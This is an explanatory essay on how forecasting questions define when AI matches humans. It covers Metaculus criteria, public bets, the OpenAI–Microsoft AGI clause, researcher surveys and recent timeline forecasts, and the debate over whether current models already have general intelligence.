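Nobody can say when "AI matches people" came true until someone writes down what would count. Forecasters call these written conditions *resolution criteria*. Before the event, the question writer has to choose the people, abilities, test conditions and pass mark, and decide who will judge the result and what happens if nobody runs the test.

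### Metaculus's "weakly general AI"

Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) opened in January 2020 and can stay open until 2200. It requires a single AI system to do four things that a typical college-educated person could easily do. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reported that in February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, counted three of the four as done.

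| Test | Requirement | Model Mollick credited |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | GPT-4.5 |
| Common sense | 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas | GPT-3 |
| Mathematics | match the 75th percentile of students on the SAT, a US college entrance exam | GPT-4 |
| Video game | explore all 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | none |

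In a Turing test, judges converse with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. The Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest, offered a silver medal for a program that judges could not tell from a person in a typed conversation. No program ever won the medal, and the contest last took place in 2019, so someone now has to decide whether another test is close enough to the Loebner test. That decision can take a while. In December 2024, Metaculus' question *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* had closed to forecasts but was still unresolved.

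A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "The jug didn't fit in the cupboard because it was too tall." A reader needs to know something about jugs and cupboards to see that "it" is the jug. GPT-3 scored just under 90% even on the original set, according to OpenAI's published results, so Mollick was generous to that model. Later models do much better.

The SAT requirement is hard to check, even though the exam has an official score. The system must work from images of the pages, and its training data must include fewer than ten SAT exams. The version of the rules that Our World in Data (2023) reproduced allows training on other mathematics problems if they are arguably distinct from SAT exams. Developers rarely publish the vast collections of web pages they train models on, so outsiders can't check how many SAT exams are included. A strict judge could reject every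 leading model for that reason alone.

The four abilities must also belong to one "unified" system that can, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or describe its progress in the game. Mollick, however, credited three different models. A current model could probably pass all three tests, but someone would still have to demonstrate that.

### Why an old video game matters so much

*Montezuma's Revenge* is a 1984 game about exploring an underground temple. It rarely rewards the player, so a program that learns by trial and error gets little guidance. Specialised programs found all 24 rooms years ago, but they needed billions of frames of practice. A hundred hours of play at 60 frames per second is only about 22 million frames.

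Metaculus still listed the question as open on 26 October 2026, even though AI had by then won games that most people would call harder. In September, GPT-6 Astra won NetHack, a notoriously difficult dungeon game, on its third attempt. Astra built its own harness and could consult the game's source code (Kenny, 2026, *An LLM Beat NetHack*). In October, four Gemini 4 agents killed the Ender Dragon in Minecraft after just over a day of play, writing 2,783 programs and using about $520 worth of tokens (Hawking, 2026, *Four AI Agents Have Slain Minecraft's Ender Dragon*).

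Neither result meets the requirement. The games are different, and a system also has to play *Montezuma's Revenge* from the picture on the screen, using the standard controls. Astra played NetHack through a text terminal, and the Minecraft agents relied heavily on code. Interpreting the picture can be the hard part. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* found that Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent that works from screenshots, struggled with spatial relationships and contrasting colours. The same essay says the Metaculus question has been "resolved in spirit" since 2020 but remains open because of the choice of game and the "unified" requirement.

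When a question requires every condition on a list to be met, the last one met determines the date, even if few people care about it. People are also bad at guessing which condition will be met last. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) predicted that the conversation test would be the hardest, because it was the only test in which people would actively try to make the machine fail.

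The slowest part may also be slow only because nobody has tried it. Suppose a system could already explore all 24 rooms, but the chance that someone runs the test and publishes the result is 3% a month. The average wait would be 33 months. Money is unlikely to be the obstacle, since 100 hours of play would cost about $2,000 at the Minecraft team's rate, but a company gains little from proving that its model can play a game from 1984.

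In October, Metaculus forecasters gave about a one-in-four chance to dates before 23 September 2026, which had already passed. Some may think a system already announced will turn out to qualify, and others may not have updated their forecasts.

### Metaculus's stronger question

Metaculus also has a question about the first "general AI system", without the word "weakly". It too was still open in October 2026. The play-money prediction market Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies its four requirements:

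- pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which participants can send text, images and audio;
- control a robot that assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from written instructions;
- answer at least 75% of the questions correctly in every subject of a large multiple-choice test, and 90% on average;
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming exercises, on the first try.

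The human standard is also different. A typical college-educated person could easily do everything on the weaker list, whereas each task on this one is something "at least some humans" can do. Few of the people who can assemble the car could also score 90% across dozens of academic subjects, so the system needs a broader range of abilities than almost any one person has.

The system must pass the Turing test "reliably", yet one successful demonstration is enough, and the same is true of assembling the car. A robot that ruins nine kits out of ten would probably finish one within ten attempts, and the rules don't require its makers to report the failed attempts.

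The knowledge test has the opposite problem, because a system that always gave the right answer could fail it. If more than a quarter of the official answers in one subject were wrong, that system would score below 75% there. The knowledge and programming tests are also public and several years old, so their questions may well be in the training data.

A question can be settled by whichever of these comes first: a demonstration, a "confident credible statement" by the developers that their system meets the requirements, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts the author picks. The date that counts is when the developers first described the system in public, which may be long before anyone decides that it qualifies. Greg Brockman's remarks about AGI in September 2026 did not settle the question, because he was talking about AGI in general and did not say that Astra could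 build the car.

Even a system that met all four requirements might not be able to hold down a job, because none of them involves working on something for weeks. Manifold's market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76% chance of yes. This is weak evidence, since only a few people had bet and the market's creator will settle it by whether they feel comfortable calling the winning system AGI.

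### Eight tasks out of ten

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, took a more forgiving approach. In December 2024 they published ten tasks and made a bet on how many AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. The AI would have to:

1. follow a new film and explain its plot and characters;
2. do the same with a new novel;
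3. write short biographies without making anything up;
4. learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours;
5. write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases;
6. write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description;
7. write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize;
8. write screenplays worthy of an Oscar;
9. make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize;
10. translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

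They treat success at eight or more of the ten tasks as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI, according to the AGI Society. This threshold makes it much less likely that one odd task will prevent a positive result. If each task independently had a 90% chance of being done and confirmed by the deadline, there would be a 35% chance of completing all ten but a 93% chance of completing at least eight.

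The threshold doesn't let an AI avoid the most ambiguous tasks, though. Only seven tasks don't mention a prize, so an AI has to complete at least one that does. The list also switches from typical people to the very best, since ordinary viewers can follow a film but hardly anyone makes discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. Someone has to judge what "worthy" means, and the prize committees may not settle it in time because Nobel Prizes often come decades after the discovery.

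The wording about new films and novels closes a loophole in a bet Marcus had offered Elon Musk, which included reading a novel and answering questions about it. *Gary Marcus*, a collection of passages from the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that language models could already discuss famous novels, because their training data included what people had written about those novels. The blog guessed that Marcus meant a novel nobody had discussed, but a forecasting question should state that condition so that forecasters don't have to guess.

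### The Kurzweil–Kapor bet

In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine would pass a Turing test by the end of 2029. The loser pays $20,000 to a charity the winner chooses. The bet has its own detailed rules and, unlike the Loebner-type requirement, doesn't depend on an outside contest.

Three judges each interview four participants, one computer and three people, for two hours apiece, a total of 24 hours. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the participants by how human they seem, and the computer must do at least as well as two of the three people. The ranking protects against lazy judges, because a judge who calls everyone human helps the computer meet the first condition but must still put the four in order.

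Detailed rules can't fix a test that measures the wrong thing. A commenter on Manifold's *AGI When?*, a market based on a similar test, objected that judges could easily identify an AI trained to be truthful, however intelligent, by asking what it had for breakfast. An AI that multiplied two ten-digit numbers instantly would also give itself away, so to pass it has to hide what it does better than people. Under the rules quoted in *AGI When?*, a computer that judges can't reliably unmask has shown "human-level intelligence". That inference is reasonable after hours of hard questions, but failing is much weaker evidence that a computer lacks such intelligence, because it may have been too honest or too good at arithmetic.

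### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For several years, a great deal of money depended on what counted as AGI. According to AI Productivity, OpenAI's original agreement with Microsoft, a major investor, said that Microsoft would lose its commercial licence to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI's own board decided that the company had built AGI.

In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed that OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. Accountants can count profits, but profits are a poor measure of ability. A company might earn that much from advertising on a mediocre chatbot. If five companies all had human-level AI, competition might keep any of them from earning it. And if the systems only had to be *able* to generate the money, lawyers could dispute whether they had met the definition before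 anyone had earned the profits.

In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. This took the final decision away from OpenAI's board. In a joint statement on 27 February 2026, quoted by Willison (2026), they said that the definition and process were unchanged.

Two months later, Microsoft and OpenAI dropped the AGI clause. Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence until 2032, and OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of revenue until 2030, up to a total cap. The payments are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison takes to mean that the clause no longer applies. The Decoder and iClarified (2026) also reported its removal.

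The difficulty of defining AGI was probably not the only reason. OpenAI wanted to sell its products through other cloud companies. Amazon had said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and Microsoft had hinted that it might dispute the Amazon deal, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). Still, two companies with excellent lawyers tried using a board, a profit figure and a panel to determine when AGI had been reached, and eventually settled on fixed dates instead.

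### Four ways to settle a question

With a **list of tests**, anyone can check the answer, and forecasters can consider each part separately. But tests become outdated. Winograd schemas seemed a good measure of common sense when researchers proposed them, and language models now solve them easily. Developers can also train for a published test. To prevent this, Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, proposed a "Turing-AGI Test" in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (Ng, 2026). A judge designs several days of work that a person or an AI does through a computer, such as training for a call centre and then taking calls. The developers don't know the job beforehand, so they can't prepare for it specifically.

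A panel of judges can reject a system that passes by a trick and handle cases the question's author didn't foresee. But forecasters then have to predict what the judges will decide as well as how the technology will develop. *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, another play-money market, depended on whether "industry experts" agreed. One trader refused to bet a larger sum on those terms because such experts "are biased". Naming the judges in advance and giving them a written standard would help, though they can still disagree about the standard or take months to decide.

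Economic outcomes are harder to fake and closer to what most people care about. In June 2026 Metaculus listed a question on whether US employment in finance and professional services would fall by more than 1% in any single month before 2030. Official statistics will settle it. But a recession or a pandemic could cause such a fall even without AI, and AI could match most of these workers for years before employers reorganised or laws allowed them to. Economic questions are therefore useful for forecasting the effects of AI, but a poor way of determining when it reached a given ability.

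Public announcements are the quickest and easiest to check. Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would claim that GPT-5 was AGI within 30 days of its release, and the answer was no. But companies have reasons to make or avoid such claims that are unrelated to what their systems can do. While the AGI clause was in force, Microsoft could have lost its licence if OpenAI had declared AGI. Announcements can also be ambiguous. Brockman was OpenAI's president when he said "For me personally, I do think we're there", but it isn't clear that he was speaking for OpenAI.

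Forecasters will study a question's wording, whatever method is used to settle it. Alexander complains that people on prediction markets and Metaculus constantly game the resolution criteria. A reader who wants to know when AI will change office work may instead get a very accurate forecast of when someone will get around to testing it on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

### A draft question, improved in steps

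Suppose an employers' association wants to know:

> When will AI match people?

This names no people and no abilities. The association cares about office work, so it tries again:

> Will an AI match skilled professionals at office work by 31 December 2030?

Two honest readers could still argue for years about which work counts and what "match" means. A list of tasks with a threshold would help:

> Will an AI do at least as well as the median of five professionals on 80 of 100 office tasks by 31 December 2030?

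A pass mark of 80% is far too high for testing whether an AI matches professionals, because a sixth professional, no better or worse than the other five, would equal or beat their median only about half the time. The pass mark should therefore be 50%. But an AI could then pass by doing half the tasks brilliantly and the other half disastrously, so the association also requires usable work on 80% of the tasks.

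A hundred tasks are too few, because an AI that would match the median on only 45% of all such tasks has an 18% chance of reaching 50 out of 100 by luck. If ten companies each entered such a system and the results were independent, the chance that at least one would pass would be 87%. With 400 tasks and a pass mark of 200, the chance falls to about 2.5% for a single system and 22% for at least one of the ten.

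The test now needs a budget. If the average task takes ten hours, five professionals on each of 400 tasks will work 20,000 hours, which costs $1.2 million at $60 an hour. Without a sponsor, the question could stay open for the same reason as Metaculus's. The association therefore pays an institute to run the test every year, and adds a rule for what happens if the institute fails to do so:

> Will one AI system pass this test by 31 December 2030? Each year from 2027 to 2030, the named institute will draw 400 new tasks at random from recent work in 20 listed office occupations and keep them secret until the test is over. Five professionals with at least five years' experience will do each task with their usual tools, for normal pay and a bonus for good work. The AI will get the same instructions and tools, one attempt, and a budget no larger than the median professional's pay for that task.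 Graders from the same occupation will mark the work without knowing who did it. The AI passes if its work is at least as good as the median professional's on at least 200 tasks and usable on at least 320. Three named judges with no financial interest in AI will settle disputes by majority vote within 60 days. The answer is Yes if any system passes, and the date of the test counts as the date of the event. The answer is No if the institute runs all four tests and no system passes. If the institute misses a test and no system passes the others, the question is void.

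## Reading forecasts of when AI will match people

Few published forecasts have rules as detailed as those the employers' association wrote. A headline often gives only a year, so the reader has to find out who made the forecast and when, what event they meant, and how likely they thought it was by that year. "AGI by 2029" might be one executive's best guess of when a machine will be as inventive as Einstein, or the year by which a panel sees a one-in-ten chance of an AI that can do clerical work.

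Forecasters usually give a *50% date*, the year by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. The same person's 10% date can be decades earlier. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, so a journalist could accurately quote either year.

### The researchers' dates of 2047 and 2116

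Those dates come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, for which Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers with recent papers at six leading venues. They asked 1,714 of them when HLMI would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked 774 about *full automation of labor*, meaning that for any occupation, someone could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions were about what would be possible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

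The team had run similar surveys in 2016 and 2022. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the 2016 forecast, which put full automation 122 years away.

| Survey | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for full automation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between those last two surveys.

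The gap between the columns is stranger. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do all or nearly all occupations. Yet in 2023 the date for occupations was 69 years later than the date for tasks. *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, a critical commentary, says the contrast "makes no sense". It gives more weight to the HLMI date, but says even 2047 is rather late.

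Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possible reasons:

- Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
- Before giving a date for full automation, people had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and name an occupation likely to be among the last to go.
- People may think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks".
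- Some may have answered when employers would adopt the machines, although the question told them not to.

The first reason can't explain much unless the researchers thought a catastrophe was very likely. The second seems more plausible, because someone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date. Asking both questions with the same introduction and no warm-up would show how much of the gap remains.

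Smaller changes of wording also moved the dates. Half the researchers estimated how many years it would take for HLMI to become 50% likely, and their combined answer was 17 years. The other half estimated the chance of HLMI within certain numbers of years, and their combined answers put the 50% date 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines both groups. But wording can't explain the whole change since 2022, because even 34 years is less than the 37 years in the earlier survey.

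The published dates also depend on how the analysts combine the answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting a curve to each person's answers and then merging the curves both involve judgement. Grace and colleagues averaged the curves. Suppose 51 researchers are certain of 2040 and 49 are certain of 2120, so the averaged curve reaches 50% in 2040. If two of the 51 switch to 2120, that date jumps by 80 years, although the other 98 people haven't changed their minds. Real answers are less extreme, but the 48-year move in the date for full automation may likewise reflect a much smaller change in typical opinion.

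It is also unclear how well the respondents represent informed opinion. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, warns that such surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about AI. Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This eases the concern that some groups were overrepresented among those who answered, but it doesn't show whether optimists are more likely to become AI researchers.

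The review also loosens the survey's definition of HLMI, describing it as the ability to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Grace and colleagues asked about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is far more demanding.

Readers can also lose track of when a survey was taken. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports answers from the autumn of 2023, but the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published it later with the same results, and some writers cite it as a 2025 paper. Grace ran the survey again in 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that in December 2024 the median researcher did not expect AI to solve a mathematical problem like the Millennium Prize problems until about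 2054.

### Same expectations, different dates

Mia and Omar agree completely about the future of AI. For each year, they predict the same share of office tasks that AI will be able to do as well as the median professional. Lena expects slower progress.

| End of | Mia and Omar expect | Lena expects |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 80% of tasks | 55% |
| 2032 | 90% | 65% |
| 2036 | 95% | 73% |
| 2040 | 99% | 80% |

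Mia calls an AI human-level once it can do 80% of the tasks, and she forecasts 2028. Omar requires 99% and forecasts 2040. Their dates are twelve years apart, but they could expect exactly the same progress. Lena uses Mia's threshold and forecasts 2040. Her date matches Omar's, but she expects AI to fail at one task in five that year, while he expects it to fail at one in a hundred.

We can tell the two kinds of disagreement apart by asking everyone when AI will reach the same threshold. At 80%, Mia and Omar both say 2028 and Lena says 2040.

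Companies can use the same ambiguity. Ng considers it reasonable to define AGI as an AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, and he complains that businesses hinting at AGI within a few quarters usually justify it with a much lower bar.

### Current forecasts and what they forecast

Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) reports Legg's latest estimate, and Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* reports Hassabis's. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives forecasts based partly on a mathematical model of AI progress. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) is a Korean article on whether anyone can grade such forecasts. It gives the results of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of experts and superforecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute. *Futures with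 Digital Minds* (2025) gives the median on Metaculus's stronger question, which involves assembling a model car.

| Forecaster | Made in | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | November 2026 | "Minimal AGI": the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform | 65% before 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | the full range of human cognitive abilities | in two to three years |
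| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| LEAP panel | April–May 2026 | AI better than the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the cost | median 2050 |
| Metaculus | June 2025 | first "general AI system" | median 2033 |

The Metaculus median was 2055 in January 2022 and moved 22 years earlier over the next three and a half years. The January 2022 forecast is the oldest in the table and predates most of the results that led other forecasters to predict earlier dates.

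Legg and Hassabis, both at Google DeepMind, give almost the same dates but are forecasting different things. The Decoder reported that Legg expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. If minimal AGI arrives at the end of 2027, full AGI would follow between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033. Hassabis made his forecast in an interview with *The Wall Street Journal Magazine*, and 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) takes it to mean 2028 or 2029. His standard sounds like Legg's full AGI, since he has proposed testing whether an AI that knows only the science of 1911 could derive general relativity. Unless Legg has since shortened the interval, Hassabis expects full AGI one to five years sooner than Legg does.

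Lifland and colleagues expect faster progress than either. An AI that beats top experts at virtually everything can also do what most people can, as Legg's minimal AGI requires. Anyone who gives the expert-beating AI a 65% chance of arriving before 2028 must therefore give minimal AGI at least 65% too, and probably more.

The panel's forecast of 2050 reflects a real disagreement about the world. Its standard is lower than that of Lifland and colleagues, because an AI could fail at a tenth of non-physical work and still pass, yet its date is more than twenty years later. The cost limit explains little of this gap if prices keep falling 13-fold a year, since even a very expensive AI would then drop below the limit within a few years. The survey's timing may explain more, because the panel answered half a year earlier, in a year when forecasts changed quickly.

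Lifland and colleagues changed their forecasts especially quickly. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, gave even odds that a *superhuman AI researcher* would arrive before 2029. A company reaches this milestone roughly when it would rather lose all its human researchers than its AIs. By November, the whole group thought such an AI would probably arrive in 2027. The main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the chance of such a large effect by November had been less than 4%.

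A surprise like that is a good reason to change a forecast, but also a reason to trust the model less. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Lifland and colleagues also tried several simpler methods, most of which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. All of these extend recent trends, so a slowdown would make them all wrong.

Their forecast for 2027 also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much, but someone might. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. If governments did so, a later date would not show that the forecast had been wrong.

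By contrast, the last line of the predictions in the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* is very imprecise. It reads "AGI 2027", and Lee points out that the report doesn't define AGI there. Benaich grades his predictions every year, and he counted two of the previous ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. He will have to choose a definition of AGI before he can grade this one.

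### When a percentage is not a probability

In 2025 the LEAP panelists considered three scenarios for AI in 2030: slow, moderate and rapid progress. They estimated what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each had occurred. The average answer for "rapid" was 23%, which the Forecasting Research Institute at first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objected that the panelists' answers were not probabilities. One panelist might see a 23% chance of progress that everybody would call rapid. Another might be sure the outcome would be ambiguous, with 23% of colleagues choosing "rapid". Both would answer 23%, but the second may think the dramatic scenario the institute described has almost no chance of happening. The institute then corrected its report, as *Introducing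 LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* records.

### People who expect much later dates

Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that human-level AI is decades away. He doubts that AI can speed up its own development much without far more computing power for experiments. He also thinks that ordinary remote jobs require abilities that benchmarks barely test, such as working coherently on one project for months. LeCun estimates that human-level AI is about a decade away. He thinks that systems trained mainly on text don't understand the physical world, and that researchers will need a different design.

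The gap between benchmarks and jobs is the better supported of these reasons. The horizons Naam estimated for real work at Google and OpenAI were more than thirty times shorter than those he extrapolated from METR's tasks. LeCun's argument has become harder to defend as a claim about reasoning in general, because AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics. But those successes are little evidence of whether a robot can work in an unfamiliar kitchen.

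Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared the predictions of people who expected HLMI by 2030 with those of people who expected it later. The second group did very slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Erdil and Lifland can expect similar benchmark scores and still disagree about what those scores will lead to, so a year of benchmark results can't settle who is right.

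### Past forecasts that came too early

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Good wrote in the same year that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century. In 1958, Simon and Allen Newell had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39 years for Deep Blue to beat Kasparov.

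More recent predictions have also done badly. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven prominent ones, five of which had been settled by September 2026. The only one that came true was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses included Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Eleven forecasts are a small sample, and the site picks the "loudest", which are more likely to be extreme.

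The site also judges one prediction by a different outcome from the one predicted. In 2016 Hinton said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, and that people should stop training radiologists. The site marks this as wrong because the number of American radiologists rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. The increase is good evidence against his advice to stop training them. But the number of radiologists also depends on how many scans doctors order and what the law allows, not just on who reads scans better, so it isn't enough to judge his claim about ability.

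Lists of failed predictions have a more general problem, which is that until human-level AI arrives, a forecast of it can be proved too early but not too late. We know Simon was wrong because his date has passed, but someone who said 2150 could be wrong by more than a century without anyone knowing yet. We should therefore expect a long record of forecasts that were too early, even if forecasters were equally likely to err in either direction. To see whether people also predict dates that are too late, we need to look at forecasts of events that have already happened.

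### Past forecasts that came too late

Todd looked at such events over the 18 months to October 2026 and found that nearly everyone had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, and AI experts less so. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, so it would have been sensible to assume that whatever they promised within six months would take six to 18 months.

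Some of Todd's own forecasts for the panel were well off. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% a year before that and 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours at the end of 2026, but models passed that mark in April. Todd and most others were right, however, that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

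The largest error concerned famous mathematical problems. In the 2023 survey, researchers expected AI to solve a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 2050. A year later, their estimate was about 2054. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems, in November 2026. That is at least 24 years earlier than the researchers expected.

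Other forecasters did not do much better. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027. In a 2025 survey cited by *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter of experts gave it at most a 30% chance by 2040, while another quarter gave it at least 81%. Events with a 7% chance should happen about one time in 14, so a single one happening doesn't prove the forecast wrong, but a forecaster whose 7% events keep happening should give higher numbers.

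Subtracting 24 years from the researchers' HLMI date as well would be a mistake. HLMI requires machines to do every task, so its date depends on the slowest one, and a breakthrough in mathematics doesn't make plumbing easier to automate. The researchers may not have treated HLMI as depending on the slowest task, since their date for it was three years earlier than their date for solving a problem of this kind.

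According to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Chief Predicts Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Achieved*, Legg has said since 2011 that AGI has even odds of arriving by 2028, which seemed very early to most of his colleagues at the time. If AGI in his minimal sense arrives by then, he will have been far more accurate than the surveys, though a single success at even odds could still be luck.

### Why there is no single date

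Even a perfect forecaster would have to choose which abilities count, and how to combine them, before saying when AI will match people. AI caught up with the best chess players, the best Go players and professional forecasters in three different decades, and there is no reason to treat any of those dates as the date for every other ability.

The order of such dates is hard to predict too. These are some of the 50% dates that researchers gave in 2023:

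| Task | Expected date |
|---|---|
| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | 2040 |
| Research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper | 2042 |
| Prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal | 2045 |
| Solve a long-standing mathematical problem | 2050 |

AI has already done the last of these, while electricians still wire new homes. Researchers were badly wrong about which of these abilities AI would gain last, and under the strict definition, AI reaches human level only when it gains the last one.

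Separate forecasts for separate abilities avoid this problem and are more useful to most readers. A hospital planning its staff for 2032 needs to know when AI will diagnose patients as well as its own doctors, at a price it can afford. Someone about to start an electrician's apprenticeship needs a forecast of when AI will be able to wire houses, and doesn't need one of when it will prove the Riemann hypothesis.

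## Judging an announcement that human-level AI has arrived

An announcement is easier to check than a forecast, because the system exists and people can test it. But the definition of human-level AI matters more now than it did when every AI was far below that level. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has compared this with a road trip, where the exact destination matters more as you get closer. A driver who leaves London for Scotland can go north for hours before choosing between Glasgow and Edinburgh. In 2010 hardly any definition of AGI would have fitted an existing system. By 2026 existing systems met some definitions but not others, so people who agreed about what a model could do still disagreed about whether it was AGI.

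Four academics argued in February 2026 that AI had reached human level. Two technology executives made similar claims in September but gave no argument for them.

### The argument in *Nature*

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment article in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answered yes. They started from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They looked for breadth, meaning ability in many domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance in each. They set no exact threshold because they thought any would be arbitrary, but they considered it clear that people have general intelligence and pocket calculators don't.

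Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. We credit other people with general intelligence because of what they say and do. We don't look inside their heads.
2. We should judge machines by the same kind of evidence, and demand no more of them than we demand of people.
3. The best language models show as much breadth and depth as we accept from people.
4. So these models have general intelligence.

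Much depends on the second step. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California San Diego, lists four things that Chen and colleagues don't require. A system needn't be perfect, since experts make mistakes in their own fields. It needn't be universal, since nobody can do every cognitive task. It needn't resemble a human mind, and it needn't be superintelligent. Chen concluded that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too". (LLMs are large language models.)

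The evidence for the third step comes in three tiers. The lowest is adequate conversation, as in a Turing test. The next is expert performance, such as gold medals at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people achieve. Chen and colleagues said that models had reached the first two.

In a 2025 Turing test, judges compared a person with a machine and took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. If the two had been indistinguishable, they would have done so about 50% of the time. The judges evidently noticed some difference and drew the wrong conclusion from it. GPT-4.5 was very good at seeming human, which is not quite the same as talking like a typical person.

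### Objections that Chen and colleagues answered

Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a discussion on a philosophy news site, quotes several of their replies.

| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| Models state falsehoods with confidence | So do people, who have false memories and biases |
| They have no body | Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech |
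| They have no model of the world | They need only be able to predict what would happen if circumstances were different |
| They do nothing until someone asks | Neither did the Oracle of Delphi |
| They need far more data than a child | A chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as an equal player who took one |

The reply about data is right if intelligence means skill. But if intelligence means efficiency in learning, as Chollet defines it, the slower learner is less intelligent even though the two play equally well.

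The reply about bodies is weaker. Daniel Story, one of the philosophers in the Daily Nous discussion, points out that Chen and colleagues defined general intelligence by what humans can do. But they also called it an anthropocentric bias to expect a machine to do tasks that involve movement. An alien who talked to us by radio might be brilliant yet fall short of doing almost everything a human can. Chen and colleagues could leave movement off the list of abilities, but then they should say so in the conclusion.

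Will Conner, in the same discussion, thinks a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in new situations, which an oracle that only answers questions doesn't do. Whether this matters depends on the task. A system can translate a contract well without any goals of its own. But running a shop for a year mostly means deciding what to do next, and a year-long test would show whether the system can do that.

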